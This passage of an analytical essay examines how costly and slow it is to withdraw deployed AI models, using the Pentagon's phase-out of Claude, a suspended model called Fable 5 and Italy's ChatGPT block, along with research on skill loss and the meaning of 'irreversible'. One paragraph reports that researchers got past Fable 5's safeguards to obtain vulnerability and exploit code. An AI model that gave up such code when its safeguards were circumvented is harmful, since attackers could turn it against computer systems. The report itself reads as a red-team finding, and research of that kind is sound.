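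Opinions differ on whether the replacements were worse. In March, one contractor told Reuters that Claude was the best model and that Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI, often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. In September, Michael said that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found Grok much faster. Michael had a decision to defend, and the contractor may have preferred familiar tools. But both could be right, because OpenAI and xAI had six months to improve their models. A slow withdrawal can become less disruptive as the substitutes get better.

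A US official who paid for Claude at home told Vincent that 20 minutes' work there would take four hours on government systems. The official was complaining about GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform for unclassified work, which did not let users build agents or connect the models to their email. Much of that gap would have remained even with Claude on the platform, so the figure is a poor measure of the effect of losing Claude.

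The blacklisting also cost Anthropic business. The company told the courts it had lost billions of dollars, but it was suing over those losses and so had reason to estimate them generously. The losses are part of the cost of withdrawal, but most of them came from the designation's effect on Anthropic's reputation and other customers, and an ordinary change of suppliers would not have caused them.

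### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

The order of 12 June against Fable 5 and its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5, came three days after Anthropic launched them. It was an export control, and the law firm Steptoe explains that under such a control, giving a foreign national access counts as an export even inside the United States. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it shut out everyone.

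The government acted after researchers at Amazon found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models could do the same. The company still trained a new safety filter, which it says blocks the technique more than 99% of the time. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, 19 days after the suspension.

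Users got back a slightly different product. The new filter blocks harmless requests more often during routine coding, and Anthropic passes the blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Returning a model to service therefore doesn't always give users back exactly what they had before.

The suspension still caused some disruption. Steptoe mentions an open letter from security experts, who complained that the order had taken the best models away from people defending computer systems. The firm also warns that a team could lose, without notice, a model it had built its work around. But few teams could have built much around this one in three days. The order named no other models, so customers could apparently go back to the Claude model they had used the week before, or switch to a competitor's.

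Fable 5 was widely available, but nobody had used it for long. The case suggests that reaching many people quickly isn't enough to make a model hard to withdraw, at least when they still have the model they used before. As with the GPT-4o update that OpenAI rolled back in April 2025, how long people use a model and what they build with it may matter more than how many people have access to it.

### Italy's block on ChatGPT

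An older withdrawal applied to one country while the service stayed available elsewhere. In late March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there on 31 March, four months after its launch. It restored access on 28 April, after giving users more information about privacy and adding an age check.

The block depended on location, so people in Italy could get around it with a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a user appear to be in another country. A national order may therefore not end use even when the developer obeys at once. The Pentagon has more control over its own networks, but it can't easily stop an employee from using Claude on a computer at home, as the official who spoke to Vincent was doing.

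### Comparing the withdrawals

The table compares the three cases. "Use after the order" means how long people continued to use the model through authorized channels.

| | Claude at the Pentagon | Claude Fable 5 | ChatGPT in Italy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time in use before the order | About 12–16 months | 3 days | 4 months |
| Who ordered it | The president and the defense secretary | The US government, through export controls | The data protection authority |
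| Notice | 6 months | None | None |
| Use after the order | About 7 months | Less than a day | About a day |
| Length of the withdrawal | No return by late November 2026 | 19 days | 4 weeks |
| Main alternatives | Models from OpenAI, Google and xAI | Older Claude models and rivals | Other chatbots, or ChatGPT through a VPN |
| Main losses | Workflows, agents and staff time | The newest model, including for security work | Ordinary access to ChatGPT |

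The model that had been in use the longest took the longest to withdraw. Three cases are too few to establish that each extra month of use slows a withdrawal, and the notice periods explain most of the difference. Anthropic could have cut off the Pentagon on 27 February if the government had demanded it. The government instead gave the military six months, probably because officials knew how much they relied on Claude.

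The withdrawal time therefore depended on how much disruption those in charge were willing to accept, as well as how long the work took. The delay past the deadline is slightly more informative than the full seven months, because six months was not enough in practice. But people who don't want to move can miss a deadline they could have met.

The time it took to withdraw Fable 5 tells us almost nothing about how much users depended on it. Anthropic could probably have turned off a two-year-old model just as quickly, but customers would have had more broken software and lost work. Measuring dependence therefore requires measuring both the withdrawal time and the losses.

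### Why seven months may mislead

Pentagon leaders objected to Anthropic's conditions and to the influence those conditions gave the company, not to a newly discovered defect in Claude. They trusted the model enough to use it in a war, so they could replace it slowly. If Claude had started inventing military targets, officials would probably have pulled it from that work within hours and accepted the disruption.

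Many users also expected the order to be temporary. The chief information officer of one federal agency told Reuters that the agency would delay its phase-out in the hope that the government and Anthropic would settle. Contractors wondered whether to switch fully or to remove Claude in a way that would let them restore it quickly. Anyone waiting for a settlement had reasons to keep waiting, since the California court ruled for Anthropic on the day the six months ended and Trump met the company's chief executive twice in late September.

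The war could have slowed the phase-out or sped it up. It made disruption more dangerous, which was a reason to keep Claude until a replacement was ready. It also gave the Pentagon a strong reason to spend money on replacing Claude quickly and to shorten the usual approvals. It is impossible to tell which effect was larger without a similar peacetime phase-out for comparison.

Other conditions made the move easier. OpenAI announced a deal to serve the classified networks within hours of the blacklisting, and Google and xAI also signed contracts. Anthropic was willing to help with a smooth transition. A bankrupt supplier, or one that had shut its model down in a dispute, could not have offered seven more months of service.

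So seven months is not a good estimate of how long a large institution would need in an emergency. The case is still evidence of supplier dependence, because a powerful customer with several willing suppliers needed months to replace one of them. But it did replace most of what it had, during a war and against the wishes of many users. That counts against the idea that an institution cannot give up a model once it has become part of important work.

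### If every supplier's models had to go

None of these cases shows what would happen if governments had to withdraw every supplier's models at once. The Pentagon moved most of its work from Claude to other language models, so it changed suppliers rather than learning to do without AI. Michael's remedy for relying on one company was "to get multiple models", which helps only while other suppliers' models remain available.

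The only example of work without a language model comes from the staff who went back to Excel, and they used it for only some tasks while better tools were on the way. Nobody had to run the whole intelligence system without a model. It is unclear how many analysts the Pentagon would have needed to do that, or how long it would have taken to train them.

An emergency order against all models would also make the exemption rule harder to apply. In the phase-out, a unit could ask to keep Claude if its work was critical and it had no viable alternative. Few units should have met that test while rival models were available. If every model were withdrawn, many more units would have no alternative, and officials would have to refuse their requests or leave much of the system running.

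Some parts of the Pentagon were becoming more reliant on AI even as they gave up Claude. One official told Vincent about a new team rule that nobody may bring work into the official's office without having "run it through AI at least once".

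## Is dependence on AI in general harder to undo than dependence on one model?

People and firms usually end their dependence on one model by switching to another, as the Pentagon did. They still rely on AI as much as before, or more if the new model is better. Even a long record of smooth replacements is therefore poor evidence of what would happen if every model of a given kind had to stop at once.

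A government might order such a stop if, for example, researchers found that all the leading models shared a flaw that let attackers control them. Suppose a clinic has ten doctors who each see 20 patients a day, and software writes up every consultation. If a doctor needs six minutes to write a note, losing the software would add 20 hours of work a day, as much as two and a half doctors can do. The clinic could hire more doctors if only its own supplier had failed. But if every clinic in the country lost its software on the same day, they would all be looking for doctors, and training one takes about a decade.

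Besides finding staff, the clinic would need templates for its notes, longer appointments and someone to check for mistakes, all of which it may have dropped when it adopted the software. Insurers may have begun to demand longer notes than anyone would type, and medical schools may have stopped teaching students to write notes. All of this can change back, but it involves several organizations, and some have to wait for others, since a school can't teach note-writing until it finds someone who still knows how to do it.

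Dependence on AI in general should be harder to undo than dependence on one model. How much harder depends on whether people can still do the work they have handed to AI.

### How many people use AI, and how many depend on it

AI use is common and growing. In the US Census Bureau's survey of firms, the share using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future*, 2026). ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of weekly users, and a 2024 Microsoft survey suggested that three-quarters of knowledge workers used language models at work (Oh, Lee and colleagues, *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!*, 2026). Anthropic says in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company added to its software in May 2026.

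None of these figures measures dependence. A bakery that drafts an advertisement with a chatbot and a call center that runs on one both count as firms using AI. A weekly ChatGPT user may need it to do a job or may only ask it for recipes. Even the share of code is ambiguous, because Anthropic's engineers might still be able to write the software themselves, only more slowly, or might no longer understand parts of it. To measure dependence, someone would have to take the AI away and see how much work people still did, how well they did it and how quickly they recovered.

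### What happens when people suddenly lose AI

Large chatbot outages should provide this test, but no published study appears to measure how much output was lost during one. In November 2025 a failure at the internet company Cloudflare disrupted ChatGPT, and news reports described how much workers had come to rely on it. But an outage of a few hours is too short to show whether work was lost or only delayed.

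Researchers have studied the effects of Italy's four-week block on ChatGPT in 2023 using records from GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023) found that Italian users' output fell by around 50% in the first two business days and then returned to normal. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which covers more than 36,000 developers in Italy and other European countries, found that the block affected the quantity and quality of output, and that the effect depended on developers' experience. *Beyond Code* (2025) describes research on the block that found no significant overall effect, but some improvement among less experienced programmers.

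If the two-day drop was real, most programmers seem to have found another way to work or got around the block with a VPN. ChatGPT was also so new that few people could have forgotten how to program without it, so a similar block today might be much more disruptive.

Oh and colleagues asked ten heavy users of language models in South Korea, most of them students, to work without the models for four days and keep a diary of the moments when they wanted one. Participants postponed or abandoned tasks, found ordinary web searches tiring and accepted lower standards in their writing. One graduate student stopped polishing her English emails to her professor. She was making less effort, but other participants lacked the skills they needed. A junior developer called himself "a developer who can't even catch a bug", and an undergraduate said she would not have joined the study if she had had a coding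 assignment that week.

Participants also reported understanding their work better and feeling that it was their own, and a couple found other people more helpful than a chatbot.

Ten people chosen for their heavy use can't show how common any of this is. They also knew they would have their chatbots back within days, so it made sense to put work off. If they had lost access permanently, they would have had to do the work eventually and might have started to relearn how.

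### Do people lose skills by using AI?

Someone who does badly without AI may have lost a skill, may never have learned it, or may not be trying. The Next Web's *Never-skilling* uses "deskilling" for an expert who gets worse from lack of practice and "never-skilling" for a novice who never gets good. The difference matters for recovery because a person who isn't trying could start again immediately and an expert can practice, but a novice has to learn from the beginning.

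The best-known evidence of deskilling is a 2025 Polish study by Budzyń and colleagues in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*. It covered 19 experienced endoscopists, doctors who examine the bowel with a camera, at four centers that had introduced AI software to mark possible growths on the screen. According to The Hospitalist, the centers then randomly chose which examinations would use the software, so the doctors worked both with and without it.

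The researchers compared 795 examinations done without AI in the three months before the software arrived with 648 done without it in the three months after. The review *Augmentation or erosion* reports that the share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. If the two groups of patients were alike, doctors missed adenomas in six more patients per hundred after the software arrived.

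This was a before-and-after comparison, so the two groups of patients may have differed. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for recorded differences, but Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, cautioned that other factors might have influenced the result (Science Media Centre Spain, *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills*, 2025). The study also can't show whether the doctors lost skill or paid less attention. A doctor who is used to software pointing out growths might look less carefully when it is off. Three months is a short time for an experienced doctor to forget what an adenoma looks like, so reduced attention seems at least as likely.

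Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) studied what happens after doctors stop using the software. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, they followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The table gives the share of colonoscopies in which the doctors found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more. A polyp is a growth that may or may not be an adenoma.

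| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group did significantly worse after AI than before it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may disappear some time after doctors stop using AI. Their results are consistent with this, but they did not observe anyone getting worse and then recovering. The software had not helped the experienced doctors find more polyps, so they may never have relied on it. The inexperienced doctors were still learning during the study, which could hide a loss of skill, and three of the seven performed 25 examinations or fewer in the last phase. The study is some evidence against a large, lasting loss, but it could easily have missed a small one.

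The evidence on never-skilling is more direct. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers two short tasks using Trio, a Python library none of them had used before. Half could ask an AI assistant for help. This group did not finish the tasks significantly faster, and they scored 17% lower than the others on a quiz taken straight afterward without AI. Because Trio was new to everyone, the lower score reflects less learning rather than the loss of an existing skill. More than half of the participants had been programming for at least seven years, so never-skilling can affect even experienced people when they have to learn something new.

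Scores seemed to depend on how people used the assistant. Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of every session and identified six patterns of use. Average scores ranged from 65% to 86% in the three patterns where people asked for explanations or otherwise engaged with the material, and from 24% to 39% in the other three. But participants chose their own approach, so keener learners may have picked the patterns with higher scores. A programmer who skipped the learning could presumably spend another half hour on Trio later. Never-skilling is much harder to repair when the skill takes years to learn, as in surgery, but no experiment has followed people for that long.

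*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) found signs of reduced effort in three experiments with 1,222 people. Some participants solved problems with GPT-5 available, then lost it without warning for the last three problems. In the better controlled of two experiments on fractions, they solved 71% of those last problems, compared with 77% for participants who had no AI at any point. In the reading comprehension experiment, they solved 76%, compared with 89%, and skipped 8%, compared with 1%.

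Each session lasted about 15 minutes, which is too short for adults to forget how to add fractions. The AI users had practiced less during the session and perhaps had less patience for hard problems. Their pay did not depend on correct answers, so they lost no money by giving up, whereas a nurse or an engineer would have good reasons to keep trying. Liu and colleagues tested people immediately after removing the AI, so their results don't show whether the effect lasted until the next day.

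Other results are mixed. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps* (2026) reports a randomized experiment that found no evidence that using AI harmed later work without it. Less educated participants did slightly better afterward. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who had asked AI for help with logic puzzles later solved 3.42 items a minute without it, and those who had not asked solved 3.86. But the people who asked for help may have been worse at puzzles to begin with.

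Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, reviews several dozen studies, including two with delayed tests that found opposite effects. In one, people who had studied with a chatbot scored 11 percentage points lower than others on a surprise test 45 days later. In the other, access to an AI assistant raised scores on tests taken without AI, and most of the gain remained after a week. Fan concludes that nobody can yet tell whether AI is eroding skills across the population, because the experiments are small and the large datasets on AI use do not record what people can do without AI. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) also cautions that recent experiments do not by themselves establish lasting skill loss.

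There is thus better evidence that AI can stop people from learning, or from trying, than that it makes experts permanently worse. This is fairly reassuring about a withdrawal of AI next year, since most working adults learned their jobs before chatbots existed, but less so about one in 2045, when fewer workers will have done so.

### Could institutions stop needing the people who would reverse course?

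A society might keep using AI even if it had enough skilled people to manage without it, because nobody with the power to withdraw it wanted to. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that this kind of dependence could develop without any AI system trying to seize power. People would hand over one task after another for sensible reasons, until economies and governments no longer depended on human participation and had little incentive to serve people.

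The argument begins with competition. If AI makes faster and better decisions, a company that insists on human checks will lose customers to one that does not, and countries face similar pressure from rivals. This is plausible where AI is better after counting its mistakes. In Shen and Tamkin's trial, AI saved no significant time, but firms may feel the pressure anyway if they believe their competitors are benefiting. One diary-study participant had come to think that "you're the only one losing out if you don't" use it. A law that binds every competitor can remove the pressure, as limits on truck drivers' hours do. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that one country could do this alone, because it would fall behind the others.

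People stop investing in skills that they expect AI to replace, possibly before it can do so. A graduate student in the diary study said she didn't need to invest in learning to code. Fan cites early research finding that companies that adopt AI have hired fewer junior staff. Fewer juniors now could mean fewer senior experts in ten years, though companies may have had other reasons to cut hiring. A shortage of experts would normally raise their pay and attract people back, but not if employers responded by buying more AI.

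The boldest step in the argument is that a government would need its citizens much less if it lived on taxes from AI companies and used AI to keep order. Governments that live on taxes from workers have a reason to keep them educated and reasonably content. They also need soldiers, police officers and officials, who can refuse orders. Kulveit and colleagues compare a government funded by AI to states that live on oil revenue, which can become less responsive to their people. But Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so a great deal depends on the institutions a country already has.

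This step also requires far more automation than exists today. Kulveit and colleagues report that about 60% of US economic output has gone to labor for over a century. A country could depend on AI for its medical notes and most of its software and still need people to do nearly all its other work.

Governments might restrain companies, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that companies also influence governments, and cite the tobacco industry's long campaign to shape policy and culture. Many governments did eventually restrict smoking, however. Kulveit and colleagues' best answer is that past societies, however badly they went wrong, still relied on people, which limited how far they could drift from human needs. Nobody can test whether institutions would correct themselves without that reliance, because no society has ever lacked it.

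*Why do we need social singularity* (2026) criticizes scenarios of this kind for assuming uninterrupted AI progress. If progress stalled early, people might rely heavily on AI but still be needed by institutions, and would keep their power to change course. Kulveit and colleagues think intervention is still possible, although they say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

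Unlike the skill studies, their argument describes how general dependence could become permanent. Its early steps have some support, but the later ones require AI to take over most human work.

### Does slow adoption leave time to adjust?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, expect these changes to take decades. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI may improve quickly in the laboratory, but organizations adopt it only as fast as they can redesign jobs, retrain staff and satisfy safety rules. They mainly compare AI with electricity. Factories took about 40 years to benefit much from electric motors because they first had to change their layout and how they organized work.

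Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish between how many people use AI and how much they use it. In August 2024, 40% of US adults used generative AI, but by one estimate it assisted with only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. They also challenge the argument from competition, arguing that a company that hands important decisions to unreliable AI will lose money. On their account, companies have commercial reasons to keep people in control, and governments will see problems in a few places before the technology is everywhere.

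The figures on working hours are now more than two years old, and use has grown since. More importantly, slow adoption can still be hard to reverse. Factories took decades to electrify, and hardly any could go back to steam today. Slow change gives people more time to notice a problem, which helps only if someone is looking for one while it is still easy to fix. But it also gives organizations time to rebuild themselves around the technology, and the last people who remember the old methods may retire in the meantime.

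### How long it took to give up leaded petrol and CFCs

Governments have withdrawn entrenched technologies before. Oil companies began adding lead to petrol in the 1920s to make engines run smoothly. The United States started to restrict leaded petrol in 1973 and banned it for cars on the road in 1996. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in 2021, 48 years after the first US restrictions. Many small aircraft still burn leaded fuel.

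Throughout this period, refiners could make good petrol without lead at a somewhat higher cost, and most new American cars ran on it from the mid-1970s. But refineries needed new equipment, older cars stayed on the road, and many poorer countries started the switch much later, so people went on breathing lead, which damages children's brains. The harm did fall well before the switch was complete. Between the late 1970s and about 1990, the average lead level in Americans' blood dropped by 78%, largely because of the change in petrol.

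Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were common in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that these gases would damage the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet radiation. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, and in 1987 governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol, a treaty to limit production. Rich countries largely stopped making CFCs by 1996 and developing countries by 2010, 36 years after the warning. Asthma inhalers were exempt for years because patients needed them, much as the Pentagon allowed exemptions for critical work that had no alternative to Claude.

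The first substitutes for CFCs still damaged the ozone layer, though less than CFCs did. Later substitutes left it intact but turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, and in 2016 governments agreed to cut those too. CFCs also stay in the air for decades, so the harm continued after production ended. Scientists expect the ozone layer over Antarctica to recover only around 2066.

In both cases people could still drive cars and keep food cold, much as before. The withdrawals were therefore like replacing a flawed AI model with a safer one worldwide, whereas giving up AI in general would be more like giving up driving. Even these withdrawals took decades.

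AI could be withdrawn faster in one respect. Governments had to wait for millions of old cars and refrigerators to wear out, but a few companies could switch off their closed models in a day. People would take longer to relearn or replace what AI had been doing. Governments could instead phase AI out gradually, as they did with CFCs, but people would have to live with its flaws in the meantime.

A general ban on AI would probably be harder politically too. DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, announced its support for international limits in 1986 and went on to sell the substitutes. AI companies would have nothing comparable to sell after a general ban.

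## Is a costly withdrawal the same thing as an irreversible one?

Leaded petrol for cars took decades to disappear, and the harm to children who had breathed the lead remained after it was gone. Whether the use of leaded petrol was reversible depends on whether one means the fuel or its effects.

The word "irreversible" causes the same trouble with AI models. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT, and the Pentagon replaced Claude in most or all of its work, so neither deployment was irreversible in the plainest sense. But both withdrawals took half a year or more and left some people worse off.

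Scientists who study environmental change often use the word "irreversible" but seldom explain it. In *The concepts of irreversibility and reversibility in research on anthropogenic environmental changes*, Buhr, Lenzi and colleagues (2024) examined 91 articles in which either concept played a substantial part. About three-quarters contained no explicit definition. Another 319 articles used the words only in passing, and 38% of those contained a warning, so writers can evidently use "irreversible" to warn readers without first saying what can't be undone.

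### What "irreversible" can mean for a closed model

In *The Concept of Irreversibility*, Manson (2007) distinguishes thermodynamic, medical and economic senses of "irreversibility" used in writing on sustainable development and the precautionary principle. He also asks whether each sense is purely descriptive or partly evaluative. Buhr and colleagues write that the word is now partly evaluative in environmental research, since people generally reserve it for changes they consider bad.

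In the strictest sense, a change is irreversible if nobody can undo it. In physics, this is true of nearly every everyday process, such as milk mixing into coffee. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2008) points out in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* that someone who plays tennis this afternoon instead of working can't get the afternoon back. By this standard every decision is irreversible, so people usually mean something narrower, like the extinction of a species. Deploying a closed model widely isn't irreversible in that narrower sense, because the developer can stop the servers. Deleting the weights might be, but that would make the withdrawal irreversible, not the deployment.

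People can also call a loss irreversible because no payment would replace what they lost. Sunstein argues that people who call the loss of a species irreversible partly mean that a species is unlike money or anything else they might get in exchange. His other examples include beaches, friendships and children. He claims only that people value such things in a different way, not that they are infinitely valuable. The GPT-4o user whose companion was called Rui lost something of this kind, whereas money would make up for the loss to a retailer whose refund assistant stopped working.

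Economists often use "irreversible" in a weaker sense, to mean that an investor can't get the money back. Advertising is a sunk cost, and so is much of the price of an office computer, because a used one sells for far less than a new one. A firm that pays for a closed model by the request has few sunk costs, since it buys no hardware, but it can't recover what it spends on fine-tuning the model or training its staff. Leaving a model has sunk costs too. A Pentagon contractor that rebuilt its software around another model would not get that money back if the government let Claude return. Almost any project has sunk costs from the first day, even one that could be dropped without harm, so they can't be what worries people about dependence on AI.

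A fourth meaning is practical irreversibility, where undoing the change would cost more than those in charge will accept. *Revocability and reversibility in societal decision-making* (Verbruggen, 2013) treats reversibility as a matter of degree, which gives this meaning a place on a scale running from flexibility through rigidity to preclusion, with irreversibility as the absolute end. The degree depends on how long the effects last, what it costs to revoke the action and whether anything can substitute for what people have lost.

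David Collingridge explained in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) why technologies tend to move along such a scale. Early on, people can change a technology easily but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, other things have come to depend on it, and changing it has become expensive and slow. *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) recounts his example of the car. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people designed and used cars, but nobody could foresee the air pollution. Now that everyone knows about the pollution, it is hard to do much about the cars.

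Finally, a change may be irreversible because undoing it takes too long. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations' climate science body, calls a change irreversible on a given timescale if natural recovery takes substantially longer than that. For an AI model, the relevant timescale depends on how fast the model does harm. A seven-month withdrawal is tolerable for a model that writes mediocre summaries but far too slow for one that invents military targets.

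An earlier version of the panel's definition, also quoted by Buhr and colleagues, compared how long recovery takes with how long the change took. If this comparison applied to dependence, the Pentagon's use of Claude would count as reversible, because it built up over a year or more and ended in about seven months.

### The objection that it only means "expensive"

A closed model in wide use can clearly still be withdrawn, so its deployment isn't physically impossible to reverse. Sunk costs are too common to matter much. The remaining reasons to call the deployment irreversible are the cost of withdrawal, the delay, and the loss of things money can't replace. Most discussion of dependence concerns cost, and a skeptic has a good case that high cost alone doesn't make a deployment irreversible.

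A skeptic can object that if a high cost is enough, "irreversible" is just a more alarming word for "expensive". Nearly every successful product would then qualify, since banks would spend a great deal to replace spreadsheets and most people would hate to give up their phones. The label also adds nothing to the decision about whether to withdraw a model. In the earlier hypothetical, replacing the model cost its 20,000 business customers $1 billion, so withdrawing it would be worthwhile if it were going to do $5 billion of harm but not if it were going to do $200 million.

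Sunstein accepts much of this. He suggests that there may be no clear line between reversible and irreversible changes, only differences in how much they cost to reverse. People can restore even a lost forest, at a price. He also points out that permanence alone doesn't justify special precautions, since losing a wisdom tooth is irreversible but doesn't call for them.

The skeptic can also argue that part of what people lose when a product disappears is the benefit it gave them. On this view, people lose more when a more useful model is withdrawn, so treating that loss as a hazard means treating usefulness as a hazard.

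This is a fair point, but it accounts for only part of the loss. Imagine two accountants who each handle 20 files a week. One starts using AI and gets up to 30. When she loses access to it, she is out of practice and manages only 15 for a few months. She has lost 15 files a week, but ten of those were gains from the AI. The other five are a loss caused by depending on it, because her colleague who never used AI still handles 20.

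For an individual, this second cost may often be small. Italian programmers who lost access to ChatGPT in 2023 seem to have recovered within days, and the Norwegian doctors did not get significantly worse after a period with AI. The cost should be larger for a company that has dismissed the people who used to do the work. Only this part of the total cost makes adopting a model riskier than never adopting one, and an estimate of the total does not show how large this part is.

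The skeptic could reply that this only calls for a better cost estimate, and that "costly" is still the right word. Finding something that still matters after every dollar is counted correctly would help show that cost alone is not enough.

### Harm that continues during the withdrawal

A harmful model goes on doing harm until people stop using it, so two withdrawals that cost the same can have very different results if one takes longer. Suppose models A and B are both harmful. Replacing A costs its users $100 million and takes a day, while replacing B costs $30 million and takes 200 days. B is much easier to withdraw if we consider only cost, but it can go on doing harm for 200 days.

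If each model does $100,000 of harm a day until its withdrawal is complete, B still has the smaller total loss, about $50 million compared with $100 million for A. If the harm is $1 million a day, the total is $230 million for B and $101 million for A. The totals are equal at roughly $350,000 a day, and above that B's is larger.

In hindsight, the skeptic can correctly include harm during the withdrawal in the estimate, as a cost like any other. But when a developer releases a model, nobody knows what faults it has or how much harm they will do each day. The developer may have a rough idea of what a replacement would cost and how long it would take, and can report both. To combine them into one figure, it has to guess the daily harm, and any error in that guess carries over into the figure.

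Verbruggen proposes measuring how revocable an action is by the cost of revoking it, which depends on time. A developer could estimate the cost of withdrawing a model overnight, in two months and in a year. The overnight cost is probably the highest, and it matters most in an emergency.

Collingridge called a decision easy to correct only if people can also discover the mistake quickly and cheaply. Withdrawal time is measured from the decision to withdraw, so it leaves out the months before anyone notices a problem, which Collingridge would count. For GPT-4o that period may have been long, given how early Dai and colleagues found signs on Reddit that users relied on it emotionally.

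Delay matters apart from cost. Whether a long delay should be called "irreversible" depends on what harm occurs in the meantime. If the harm is wasted money, the developer could compensate people afterward, so "slow" is an adequate word, but completing the withdrawal can't help anyone who died while it was under way.

### People who can block a withdrawal

A cost estimate adds up everyone's gains and losses, but nobody decides whether to withdraw a model that way. Suppose a flawed model does $10 of harm to each of 10 million people, or $100 million in all. Withdrawing it would prevent that harm but cost 400 companies $100,000 each, or $40 million in all, so society would be $60 million better off without it.

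The companies have far more reason to fight than the public does. A firm facing a $100,000 bill may hire a lawyer or threaten to take its business elsewhere, whereas hardly anyone will write a letter over $10. The model could therefore stay in service even though the benefits of withdrawing it would be more than twice the costs. Governments could prevent this by compensating the companies out of the $100 million. Replacing the model would cost just as much, but the companies would have no reason to block the withdrawal. So a withdrawal can be blocked for reasons other than its total cost.

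The people who could object may also control the information. In *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, Genus and Stirling describe Collingridge's concern that organizations with a stake in an established technology can shield it from criticism, especially where outside scrutiny is weak or secret. They also report his view that competition can narrow thinking until rivals only try to improve the same technology instead of looking for alternatives.

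This reply is sound in theory, but the cases so far offer it limited support. Users got OpenAI to restore GPT-4o the first time but not the second. Pentagon leaders took Claude away even though many staff disliked losing it. Anthropic objected to the order against Fable 5 but obeyed it the same day. In each case, the people who lost most could complain or delay the withdrawal but could not veto it.

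Opponents might have more success against a withdrawal of AI in general, because they would include most large companies and much of the public. Even then, "irreversible" could mislead, because a blocked decision can become possible again after an election, a lawsuit or a disaster. Two of the researchers whom Buhr and colleagues cite on restoring ecosystems similarly say that reversibility often depends on "costs and public support". Public support can change much faster than an ecosystem.

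### Losses that remain when access returns

A withdrawal can be more than costly, because giving the model back would not end the problem for some people. In the experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, an offer to restore an AI companion that had turned cold only partly reduced how much people expected to mourn.

Sunstein (2018) explains in *Irreparability as Irreversibility* that a loss may be irreparable because nothing can restore what people had, or because what can be done is not enough. Such cases are hard to settle because outsiders may never know whether a remedy is enough. For example, OpenAI can check that a restored model gives the same answers as before, but not whether someone who has watched a companion disappear will trust it again.

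In Verbruggen's terms, the disagreement is about whether a substitute is good enough, which depends on how much people value the particular thing they lost and how much they value what it did for them. The same withdrawal can therefore be easy to reverse for someone who used GPT-4o to draft emails and impossible to reverse for Rui's user, even though both paid the same subscription.

Lost skills are a weaker example, since people can usually practice again or learn from someone who still has the skill. But if a profession stops training people for 20 years, the last experts may retire before anyone realizes they were needed. A new generation would then have to work out much of the skill for itself. Society would probably recover it eventually, but too late to help people who needed it in the meantime, such as patients.

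The wisdom tooth example is still a problem for this reply, because many losses are permanent but trivial. A loss must be serious as well as permanent before it justifies much. US courts apply a similar standard when someone asks them to halt a project before a full trial. According to Sunstein, the person must show that irreparable harm is likely, and the harm must also be serious. Losing the only companion one talks to about suicidal thoughts might meet that standard, but losing a favorite writing style would not.

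This reply also complicates the argument from irreversibility to caution, because the withdrawal itself causes some of the permanent losses. A developer that removes a model to protect some users may do lasting harm to others. Sunstein finds the same difficulty in climate policy, where cutting fossil fuel use could mean building nuclear plants that carry their own irreversible risks. He concludes that we have to compare the size and likelihood of the losses on every side.

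### Stopping a model and undoing its effects

Much of the confusion between costly and irreversible withdrawals comes from treating a deployment and its effects as one thing. In *Reflections on the Reversibility of Nuclear Energy Technologies*, Bergen (2017) compares nuclear power in India, France and the United States, and defines a technology as reversible if a society can both stop developing and deploying it and undo its undesirable outcomes. A country can close its reactors, but their radioactive waste will remain a concern for thousands of years.

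Turning a system off prevents new mistakes but doesn't correct the ones it has already made. Suppose the clinic's note-writing software has been recording some patients' doses wrongly for a year. After the clinic turns it off, the wrong doses stay in the patients' records until someone finds them, and a doctor may already have prescribed the wrong amount. Similarly, if a model has added a security flaw to thousands of programs, retiring the model leaves the flaw in all of them.

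Bergen counts both institutional and material changes among the outcomes. If the clinic had shortened its appointments, for example, they would stay short until someone rearranged the schedule.

Turning a model back on does not by itself restore what users had before. Pentagon staff who lost agents they had built for Claude would need to find the old files or rebuild the agents. When Fable 5 came back, it had a stricter filter.

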